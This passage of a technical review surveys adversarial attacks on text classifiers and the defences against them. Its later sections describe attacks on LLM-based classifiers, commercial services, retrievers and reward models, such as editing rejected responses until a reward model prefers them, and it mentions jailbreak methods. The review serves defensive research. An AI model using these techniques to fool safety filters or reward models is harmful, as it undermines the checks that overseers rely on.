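Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, extended the comparison to six datasets and several newer models. On SST-2 film sentences, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 6.6% without a defence, 8.6% with FreeLB, 8.7% with PGD and 10.7% with TAVAT. FreeLB lowered RoBERTa's accuracy under the same attack from 7.8% to 6.4%. Training RoBERTa took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long with FreeLB and 4.1 to 10.2 times as long with PGD.

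These results are consistent with those for FreeLB++. Wang and Lin set the limit on perturbation length at 1 but took only five steps of 0.03, starting from 0.05, so by the formula above their perturbations could not be much longer than 0.2. They also ran their attacks with default settings, without Li and colleagues' cap on the number of changed words.

The best methods in this benchmark raise the temperature during training and need almost no extra time. A high temperature pulls the probabilities together, so the model has to push its raw scores further apart to reduce the loss. On film-review sentences, this raised a DeBERTa model's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%. However, widely separated scores make a model overconfident once the temperature returns to normal. Raina and colleagues, who had proposed the method, corrected for this when they tested it on the same dataset,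 and accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8%. Wang and Lin report no such correction, so much of their larger gain may not be real.

FreeLB++ has mixed results in other papers. *Adversarial Robustness through Dynamic Ensemble Learning* (2024) reports 55.9% to 62.9% for it on AG News under three attacks. *GenFighter* (2024) omits its results with RoBERTa on AG News and SST-2 because they were so poor. For ordinary FreeLB under TextFooler, *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports 28.9% on IMDB, close to Li and colleagues' figure, but 49.9% on AG News, 18 points above theirs. The choice of model and small differences in set-up can therefore matter as much as the choice of defence.

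### Do the attacks keep the correct label?

In all these figures, an altered text counts as an error whenever the model's answer changes. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) disputed Jin and colleagues' claim that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic attack 2.70. In one positive review, an attack had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

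They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected swaps that a grammar checker flagged. People now agreed, on average, that the texts kept their meaning. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Li and colleagues' minimum sentence similarity of 0.84 is much closer to that of the original TextFooler.

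In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people individual word swaps with the surrounding words and asked whether the meaning survived. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps got an average rating above "somewhat agree". An attack usually makes several swaps, and it is valid only if all of them are acceptable. If each swap has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all are acceptable is about 6% for two swaps and about 1% for three. Averaging over the number of swaps the attacks made, the researchers estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid and under 2% of BERT-Attack's.

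The word lists are one cause. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps that the PWWS attack made on AG News. Only 20% used a synonym for the right sense of the word, and 75% used a synonym for another sense. In "I highly recommend it", for instance, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" but doesn't fit. TextFooler's method of finding neighbours did no better, since only about one of 30 candidates for a word was a dictionary synonym in any sense.

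A text can lose its exact meaning and keep its correct label, and a classifier's mistakes are judged against that label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people judge the sentiment of original and attacked reviews. They gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals, 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 71.1% of BERT-Attack's. The difference between the originals and TextFooler's texts was not statistically significant. However, people recognized 60% of the texts from the nine attacks studied as computer-altered.

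BERT's measured accuracy under attack depends heavily on which attacks count as valid. In Li and colleagues' test, TextFooler lowered its accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 10.3%. If about 3% of the successful attacks changed the review's true label, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' figures suggest, the corrected accuracy is about 13%. If only 4% of the successful attacks were valid, as Hauser and colleagues estimate, it is about 89%. The 89% figure is too high, because an attacker restricted to valid edits would search for other ones. The stricter TextFooler does this, and its success rate of 13.9% would leave BERT at about 79%.

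For a sentiment classifier, whether an edit preserves the correct label matters more than whether it reads naturally, so BERT's weakness to TextFooler is probably real. An attacker who also has to write naturally, such as someone posting fake reviews, would find the attack much harder than the benchmark suggests. BERT-Attack's figures are less trustworthy, because a defence gets credit for keeping its original answer even when the edit has made that answer wrong. This could also change the ranking of defences. In Ivgi and Berant's tests, where human readers checked the edits, online training on real substitutions, which Li and colleagues didn't include, beat FreeLB by 16 points on IMDB.

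### Classifiers built from large language models

Wang and Lin left large language models out of their benchmark. In preliminary tests, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (3.8 billion) were less accurate on unaltered text than BERT and related models, so Wang and Lin considered robustness figures for the larger models misleading.

Other researchers have adapted word substitution to models that answer prompts. These models may return only a label, which deprives TextFooler of the scores it needs, much as majority voting does. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instead prompts the model for its confidence and uses the answer to guide the substitutions. One of the methods it compares against needs no confidence estimate. That method replaces many words at once until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can.

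*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does not query the target while searching for substitutions. It looks for ones that fool a group of other classifiers, weighted differently each time. It first changes more words than the rules allow, then restores those that matter least. It then sends a few of the most promising texts to the target and succeeds if any of them works. In tests that included large language models and commercial services from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, it succeeded more often than earlier attacks of this kind. Robustness that depends on hiding scores offers little protection against such an attack.

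*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) instead uses language models to write the altered texts, and its attacks on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B also fooled models not used in the search. Both target models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Li and colleagues' benchmark, which tests many trained defences against the same attacks, also seems to have no equivalent for classifiers built from large language models. Work on new defences still often uses much smaller networks. For example, *S-GBT* (June 2026) reports gains of up to 23.4 points under attack over the best earlier method, for convolutional networks and LSTMs.

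## How are text models defended against typos and character edits?

A typo can turn a familiar word into an unknown one or break it into unfamiliar pieces. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect language models, gives the example of "doctor" typed as "doctro". The tokenizer of multilingual BERT (mBERT) has a token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "##tro", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word.

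A model that reads single letters avoids the split, but changing one letter can still change how it represents a word. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined their news classifier, which computes a vector for each word from its letters. When they changed "local" to "loral", the words with the nearest vectors included "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the nearest five. When they changed "lowered" to "owered", its vector was next to the one for "powered".

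### How many edits a short word allows

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts single-character insertions, deletions and replacements. "Hello" is one edit away from "Helo" and "Hallo", and two away from "Haloo". Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "doctro" for "doctor", counts as two edits, though some papers count it as one.

With an alphabet of 26 lowercase letters, the word "film" has 230 versions at a distance of one edit:

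- Deleting a letter gives 4 versions: "ilm", "flm", "fim" and "fil".
- Replacing a letter gives 4 × 25 = 100, including "firm" and "fill".
- Inserting a letter gives 126. Five places and 26 letters make 130 combinations, but four are duplicates. For example, adding an "f" before or after the first letter gives "ffilm" either way.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a text of $n$ characters has at most $(2n+1)(A+1)$ versions within one edit, where $A$ is the size of the alphabet. For "film" the limit is 9 × 27 = 243, which is slightly too high because it counts the original and some other versions more than once. An AG News item can have up to 85,686 versions within one edit if the attacker may use any character in the dataset, or 722 if they may only replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key. An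 evaluator can check that many versions of a single text, but the number grows exponentially with the number of edits.

Character edits seldom change the correct label, which is an advantage over synonym substitutions. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to classify news items, median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on versions that had fooled the classifier. But changing one letter can turn "film" into "firm", so some attacks and defences forbid edits that produce another real word.

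### Training on noisy text

The easiest defence is to put random typos into the training data. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested how well this works for systems that translate French, German and Czech talks into English. They made artificial noise by replacing one letter in each word with one from a neighbouring key, or by shuffling all the word's letters. For natural noise, they collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' texts, and replaced every word for which they had a recorded mistake. This changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts.

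They then trained the same character-based network on each kind of noise and tested it on all of them. The table gives BLEU scores for French. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher scores are better.

| Noise in training | Clean text | Scrambled letters | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
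| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of noise worked well for that kind but hardly helped with the others. Training on scrambled letters even made keyboard typos harder to translate. Neither kind of artificial noise helped with natural errors, which matter most in practice. Training on a mixture gave good results on all three kinds but lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points.

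The high score for training on natural errors probably overstates how well the network would handle a new writer's mistakes. Belinkov and Bisk took the errors for the training and test texts from the same list, so the network had seen many of the test misspellings during training and could learn them like ordinary words.

Natural errors also follow patterns that random typing noise does not reproduce. In a sample of about 40 German mistakes, 34% were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were omitted letters, which none of the artificial noise produced.

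Training on a better mixture of artificial noise partly carries over to natural errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that it regained 20% of the BLEU score lost to natural errors in Czech and 50% in German, while scores on clean text changed by less than a point. In the German test with the most errors, the score rose from 12.5 to 23.3. Inserted letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had not used, were the second most helpful kind of noise. But the same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate benchmark of noisy text, so success on one collection of real mistakes doesn't guarantee success on another.

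### Training on the most harmful edits

Training on random typos also prepares a model poorly for an attacker who chooses the edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared three kinds of adversarial training on AG News, using their HotFlip method to pick character replacements from the gradient. HotFlip replaced 20% of the characters in each text during training, and a stronger version of the search could change up to 10% at test time.

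| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 98.2% |
| Random character replacements | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| Perturbed character embeddings | 8.0% | 87.4% |
| HotFlip replacements | 7.7% | 69.3% |

HotFlip training was the most effective and slightly improved accuracy on clean text. If the success rate refers to texts that the model first classified correctly, accuracy under attack rose from about 2% to 28%, a large gain that still leaves the classifier easy to fool. The experiment tested only character replacements, because the method takes much longer to generate insertions and deletions, so it doesn't show how accurately the trained model classifies text with a missing letter.

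Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses all three kinds of edit and needs no gradient. It first tries a space at each position in the text, including the gaps between characters, and measures the loss each time. It then tries every character at the 20 positions where the loss was highest, makes the single edit that raises the loss most, and repeats the process on the altered text. On SST-2 film sentences, Charmer succeeded against an ordinary BERT model in every attempt, with an average of 1.5 edits.

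Training BERT against the Charmer attack cut the attack's success rate from 64.0% to 20.3% with one edit per sentence. Accuracy under attack rose from about 33% to 69%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe as minimal but which would matter in many applications. They also used the same attack for training and testing, which tends to favour the defence.

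The search is slow, and it is awkward to run on a whole batch at once because the number of positions varies with the length of the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* solves this with a simpler search called LEAF, which tests a space at 50 random positions, picks the most harmful position, and tries 50 random characters there. Every text therefore needs the same number of model runs.

LEAF trains the text encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space. Training moves the embedding of an altered caption towards the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered caption. This needs no labels, and other systems that use CLIP can use the new encoder without being retrained.

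On a small CLIP model, attacking a batch of 128 captions took 118 seconds with Charmer and 3.2 seconds with LEAF. Models trained with the two attacks had almost the same accuracy on AG News when Charmer attacked them, at 60.2% and 59.8%. On a larger model, training with LEAF raised accuracy under one Charmer edit from 44.5% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Training on random edits gave about half that improvement. LEAF's gain is more convincing than the one in the Charmer experiment because the test attack was stronger than the one used in training. The LEAF-trained model was also more accurate than ordinary CLIP when the attacker could make up to five edits, although it had trained on only one.

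The training attack had to avoid creating new English words. The model's accuracy at recognizing photographs fell from 74.7% to 72.6% with this rule and to 65.5% without it. The larger drop probably occurred because an edit can turn "cat" into "car", and training then teaches the model to give captions about different things the same embedding.

More recent work uses a wider range of edits. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) describes adversarial training for methods that update only a small part of a model's parameters. In each batch, the training perturbs the embeddings of some texts and edits the characters of the others. The edits include spelling by sound, as in "fone" for "phone", and replacing a letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same.

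### Correcting the spelling first

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a second network, a word recognizer, in front of an unchanged classifier to restore the intended words. The recognizer represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. For other typos, it uses the surrounding words to choose the most likely original from a list of 10,000 words. Because it learns from corrupted text without labels, it can work with several classifiers.

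When the recognizer meets a word it cannot identify, it has three options. It can pass the string on unchanged, ask a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary, or replace the string with a neutral word such as "a". The second recognizer made the fewest mistakes, with 6.9% of words wrong in a test on film reviews, compared with 10.6% for the neutral word. Yet the neutral word protected BERT slightly better:

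| Defence for BERT | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, passes string on | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, asks second recognizer | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, uses neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Pruthi and colleagues explain this by how many different inputs an attacker can force on the classifier. They define the sensitivity of a recognizer as

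$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{u(s)}{n}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of altered versions of sentence $s$ and $u(s)$ is the number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier after correction. Suppose an attacker tries 100 typos of "beautiful", and the recognizer restores 90 of them. If it passes the other ten on unchanged, the classifier can receive 11 different inputs, and the sensitivity is 11%. If it replaces all ten with "a", there are only two possible inputs and the sensitivity is 2%. The recognizer makes ten mistakes in both cases, but the attacker has far fewer chances to find one that fools the classifier.

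For models that split words into pieces, sensitivity was 30.3% when the recognizer passed strings on, 14.7% with the second recognizer and 11.3% with the neutral word. Sensitivity also helps explain why typos hurt BERT more than an older network that knew only whole words. The older network gives the same unknown-word vector to nearly every misspelling, so most of the attacker's options are identical. One edit reduced its accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%, a smaller fall than BERT's.

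Adversarial training barely helped in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, in contrast to the later Charmer result. They used a different method, collecting successful attacks in rounds and fine-tuning the model on a random selection of them. They found that the model learned the training examples but failed when an attack changed words it hadn't seen altered before.

### Giving confusable words the same code

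A recognizer offers no guarantee, because it may fail on an untested typo. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaces the recognizer with a fixed table that assigns every word and every typo to a code, usually shared by several similar words. The classifier receives only the codes. If a word and all its typos share a code, none of those typos can change the prediction.

But different words can share a typo. Both "at" and "aunt" can become "aut", so the table can protect both words only by giving them the same code. Linking all words that share a typo produces long chains, like the chains of synonyms that put "good" and "terrible" in one class. For example, "at" and "about" have no typo in common, but "abet" shares typos with both, so all three get the same code.

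Jones and colleagues therefore balance two quantities. Stability is high when an attacker can move a word to few different codes. Fidelity is high when frequent words keep separate codes, so that the classifier can still tell them apart. If $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ and $B(w)$ is the set of codes that its typos can reach, the stability of a set of clusters $C$ is

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lvert B(w)\rvert.$$

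For fidelity, each word starts as a vector $v_w$ with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. A code's vector $\mu_{c(w)}$ is the average of the vectors of its words, weighted by frequency:

$$\mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_{c(w)}\rVert^2.$$

Jones and colleagues look for clusters with a high value of $\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$, with $\gamma$ set to 0.3. Suppose a language had only three words: "at" (frequency 0.6), "about" (0.3) and "abet" (0.1). A typo that could come from either of two words gets the code of the more frequent one.

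| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | −1.2 | 0 | −0.840 |
| "About" and "abet" together | −1.1 | −0.15 | −0.815 |
| All three together | −1.0 | −0.54 | −0.862 |

If each word has its own code, typos of "abet" can map to any of the three codes, but this reduces stability only slightly because "abet" is rare. Giving all three words one code makes them perfectly stable but removes the distinction between two common words. The best choice here is to merge only "about" and "abet". For the real table of 100,000 words, the algorithm starts with separate codes and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that improves the score most.

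The experiments let an attacker make one edit inside every word, as long as the word's first and last letters stayed the same. Swapping two neighbouring letters counted as one edit. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under this rule. The results are averages over six GLUE tasks.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
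| BERT with random typos in training | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| BERT with word recognizer | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| BERT with codes, stability only | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with codes, balanced | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The first three results come from a limited search, so the true values may be lower. The last two are true robust accuracy. For 66% of SST-2 sentences, every allowed combination of typos produces the same sequence of codes, and most other sentences have only a few possible sequences, so a computer can check them all. Jones and colleagues counted the rare sentences with more than 10,000 sequences as failures.

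In exchange, BERT loses 10 points of clean accuracy, though the loss varies by task. It was about 6 points for detecting paraphrased questions and more than 15 on MNLI, where a model compares the meaning of two sentences and small words can decide the answer. Balancing stability with keeping information worked better on both measures than maximizing stability, because a model that loses too much information makes more mistakes even without typos.

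### When the attacker breaks the rules

Both defences assume that the attacker leaves the first and last letters of a word unchanged. Psychologists have found that people can easily read words altered this way, but a spammer has no reason to follow that rule. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked both systems with Charmer on SST-2, first under five restrictions and then removing one restriction at a time. The table shows the attack success rates with up to ten edits.

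| Restriction removed | Word recognizer | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave words under four letters alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Keep the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Keep the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lowercase letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The encodings were as robust as their proof guaranteed against the typos it covers, but they failed once attackers could also use characters other than lowercase letters. These include the space, which splits a word in two, as in TextBugger's "f oolish".

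Successful unrestricted attacks on the word recognizer needed 1.28 edits on average, so at least 72% of them needed only one. Without a recognizer, a single edit made the same BERT model fail in 64% of attempts, so the recognizer seems to have made unrestricted attacks easier. If the recognizer handles an edit badly, it can remove the whole word or replace it with another, whereas BERT alone might still have interpreted the word from its pieces.

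### Certificates for edit distance

A proof that covers every character edit would remove this weakness. Interval bounds cannot easily provide one, because an insertion shifts all the later characters and the method needs inputs of fixed length. LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), instead limits how much one edit can change a classifier's scores.

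Let $g(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over another class for text $x$. If every edit can change the lead by at most $G$, then

$$\lvert g(x) - g(x')\rvert \le G\, d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ is the edit distance. A lead of 2.4 with $G = 1$ therefore survives any two edits. For a network with one convolutional layer, $G$ is the product of three numbers. The first is the largest change that one edit can make to the character embeddings. The second limits how much the convolutional layer can amplify that change, given that each character falls into several overlapping windows. The third is the distance between the two classes' weights in the last layer. During training, the method divides the output of each layer by its own limit, which keeps $G$ at or below 1.

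LipsLev calculates a certificate in one run of the model. On AG News, this took about a hundredth of a second per text, while checking all single edits took 29 seconds. The best model had a clean accuracy of 74.8%, and LipsLev certified 38.8% of the items against one edit and 13.9% against two. The exhaustive check found that the model was right on 62.1% of items under every possible single edit, so the certificate misses more than a third of the items that are safe against one edit.

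The results on SST-2 are of little practical use. The best model certified 18.7% of sentences against one edit and 1.8% against two, with a clean accuracy of 69.7%. Networks of the same design reach 86% to 89% with ordinary training. A classifier that gave every sentence the same answer would be right about half the time, regardless of edits. Long texts are easier to certify because one character matters less in them. In a test on only 50 long news articles, the method certified 91.3% against one edit and 75.3% against two.

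Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending the proof to models like BERT. Tokenizers group characters in ways that the calculation doesn't cover, transformers tend to perform poorly on single-character input, and there is no fixed limit on how much a standard transformer's output can change when its input changes. The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional classifiers.

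Random deletion works with any classifier. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced it for sequences in general, and *CERT-ED* (2024) adapted it to text with more than two classes. Like RanMASK, the method takes a vote over incomplete copies of a text, but it deletes each token with a fixed probability instead of hiding words. Its certificates therefore also cover inserted and deleted tokens. With a deletion probability of 90%, three changed tokens can affect at most $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%, of the vote.

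*AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary from text to text. When the method deletes tokens, its certificate counts edits in tokens, so the number of edits can differ from the number of typing errors. With mBERT's tokenizer, typing "doctro" for "doctor" replaces one token and inserts another, which counts as two edits.

### Costs and accuracy on film sentences

Four of these defences have results on SST-2, which allows a rough comparison.

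| Defence | Clean accuracy | Main cost | Result when attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer training | 92.4% → 87.2% | An attack on every training batch | One edit succeeds in 20% of attempts |
| Word recognizer | 90.3% → 88.3% | One extra network, reusable | One edit succeeds in at least 72% |
| Robust encodings | 93.8% → 83.1% | One table, reusable | 80.7% proved safe from edits inside words; up to ten unrestricted edits always succeed |
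| LipsLev | about 86% → 70% | Works only for small networks | 18.7% proved safe from any single edit |

Against an attacker who can type anything, adversarial training looks like the best of the four defenses, even though it doesn't prove that the model is robust. It is also the only one that can be adapted to a new kind of edit by adding that edit to the training attack. If the errors are ordinary typos, the word recognizer may be the better choice, since it lowers clean accuracy by only two points and such errors aren't aimed at its weak points.

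### Large language models and models that read bytes

Larger models are still vulnerable to typos. Charmer fooled Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, on 95.5% of the SST-2 sentences it attacked, with an average of 2.6 edits. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested ordinary typos by imitating slips on the keyboards of different languages. The typos consistently lowered performance, most of all on tasks that required reasoning or writing. Both small and large models became noticeably worse, and more worked examples in the prompt didn't help. These experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more robust.

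Part of the damage from typos comes from the tokenizer. *TokSuite* found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable than those with smaller units, which split the correct and misspelled versions of a word more consistently.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tested this explanation by training four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. Three split words into pieces, and the fourth, CANINE, reads characters. With character noise at a rate of 0.1, CANINE kept 70% of its clean performance and the others kept 49% to 55%. Under word-level noise, all four kept 85% to 90%. This is good evidence that splitting words causes much of the problem, although CANINE still lost 30% of its performance without splitting them.

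Reading bytes, the units in which computers store characters, may also help a model learn from noisy training data. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into versions that read bytes, then fine-tuned the original and the byte-level versions on altered questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The best byte-level version scored 69.9 for overall robustness, about a point above the original. The gap was larger when the test put spaces between characters. The original still scored 46.6 after ten passes through the training data, while the byte-level model improved from 48.8 to 56.1.

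Most developers still use subword tokens because they make training more efficient. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and performance on downstream tasks.

Better results under noise also don't show that byte-level models resist an attacker. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a network that read only characters fell from 70.3% to 32.6% after one chosen edit, a larger drop than for the network that read whole words. An attacker has more distinct inputs to try against a model that distinguishes every character. The 2026 comparisons measured performance under noise and did not include a search for the most harmful edits.

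## Does training against one kind of edit protect against others?

A model in use will receive text with edits that its developers never trained it on. Robustness transfers if training against one kind of edit also helps against another.

In tests on classifiers, protection against one kind of edit often transfers poorly to edits that work differently. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that training BERT against Charmer, their character attack, didn't make it more robust to token swaps. After training with TextGrad, which uses gradients to swap tokens, character attacks succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often than after ordinary training.

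Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained spam filters against some edits and held others back. Performance on the two sets differed by at most 2.3 points when the held-out edits belonged to the same family as the training edits, but by 19.8 points for homoglyphs, which are look-alike characters from other alphabets. Spammers could use homoglyphs in practice, since the characters arrived intact when the researchers texted them between phones. *destroR* reports better transfer between attacks on Bangla classifiers but no matched test of undefended models, so the size of the gain is unknown.

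### One test for three kinds of model

The broadest comparison is in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, February 2026), which covers three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker improves the order of the best candidates, and a reward model estimates how much people would like a chatbot's response.

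An attack on a retriever or reranker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. An attack on a reward model edits a response that people rejected until it outscores the one they chose. Three attacks work this way:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip swaps replace tokens with the help of the gradient.
- Masked-model swaps replace words with ones that a language model considers likely in the context.

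A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all.

To train against simple edits, HotFlip swaps or inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues made one altered copy $x'$ of each training text $x$ and added a penalty to the loss:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. If an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$, and if it lowers the score, there is no penalty. PGD training instead takes one gradient step on the embeddings, and paraphrase training penalizes any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase. A combined method uses all of these except paraphrase training.

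The table shows attack success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained at medium strength. The numbers in brackets are the average steps per attack.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71.4) | 1.79% |
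| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 2.04% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (65.8) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (73.5) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |

HotFlip training helped almost as much against simple edits as against HotFlip itself, while PGD training did little against either. Only training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the attack that inserts them. The combined method was best or tied for best in every column except the success rate of masked-model swaps, and accuracy on unaltered responses barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.9%. However, when Tamber and colleagues increased the strength of HotFlip training alone, it resisted swaps better. HotFlip's success rate fell to 42.0% and that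 of masked-model swaps to 89.7%, with 62.8% accuracy on unaltered responses.

Some successes of the masked-model attack may not be clear errors. In one example, the rejected response explains how to build a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps, it ends by calling such content dangerous and illegal. It seems reasonable to score the edited response somewhat higher, but not above a plain refusal.

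The low success rates for inserted sentences are also misleading, because this attack involves no search and the rates are averages over many random insertions. If each insertion had an independent 2.33% chance of working, an attacker who tried 100 sentences would succeed about 90% of the time. At 0.03%, the attacker would succeed about 3% of the time. Real attempts on the same text are not independent, but the drop probably matters more than it appears to from such small percentages.

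### Why count the steps?

The combined training lowered the success rate of masked-model swaps only slightly, from 99.3% to 97.0%, but it raised the average number of steps from 48.6 to 83.1. Each step tests 256 altered texts, so the attacker has to score about 21,300 texts instead of 12,400.

An attack's success rate depends on how many steps the attacker is allowed. Suppose an attack needs 50 steps to fool one model and 80 to fool another. With a limit of 512 steps, as in these tests, the success rate is 100% for both models, which hides the difference between them. With a limit of 64, it is 100% for the first and 0% for the second, which exaggerates the difference. The step counts show that the second model takes 60% more steps to fool.

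Tamber and colleagues recorded every failed attack as 512 steps, so their average step counts partly reflect how many attacks failed. Among successful attacks, masked-model swaps took an average of about 45 steps before the combined training and 70 after it.

They also measured how much a small attack budget flatters a defence. They trained a retriever strongly against simple edits, then attacked it with two versions of the same search:

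| Attack budget | Ordinary retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 64 texts per step | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| Up to 512 steps, 256 texts per step | 99.66% | 78.01% |

With the small budget, training seems to stop nearly nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it stops only about two in ten when the attack is allowed up to 16 times as many trials.

Many results in earlier sections come from a single attack budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) argues that such experiments support only limited conclusions, since more computation for the attacker or the defender could change the success rate drastically. Measuring how much computation attacks use can also reveal that a defence works only against those that need a lot. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that increasing a language model's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters protected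 it well against GCG, which needs a lot of computation, but hardly at all against JailBroken, which needs little.

### Which patterns hold across models?

The next table gives the average number of steps that HotFlip attacks took against each kind of model.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.2 | 61.8 | 93.8 |
| Simple edits | 20.3 | 106 | 176 |
| HotFlip swaps | 18.4 | 178 | 258 |
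| PGD on embeddings | 17.4 | 76.2 | 123 |
| Inserted sentences | 16.0 | 52.4 | 142 |
| Paraphrases | 16.1 | 55.4 | 118 |

Training on simple edits, HotFlip swaps or perturbed embeddings made all three models harder to attack with HotFlip, although the gains for the retriever were tiny. In every case, these three training methods also increased the number of steps needed for attacks that use simple edits or masked-model swaps. All of these attacks build up many small changes to existing text, which may be why training against one helps against the others.

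Training against small changes did not reliably protect models against inserted sentences. Training the reranker on simple edits even raised the success rate of insertions from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on insertions lowered their success rate for every model, from 31.2% to 10.2% for the retriever and from 21.1% to 0.2% for the reranker.

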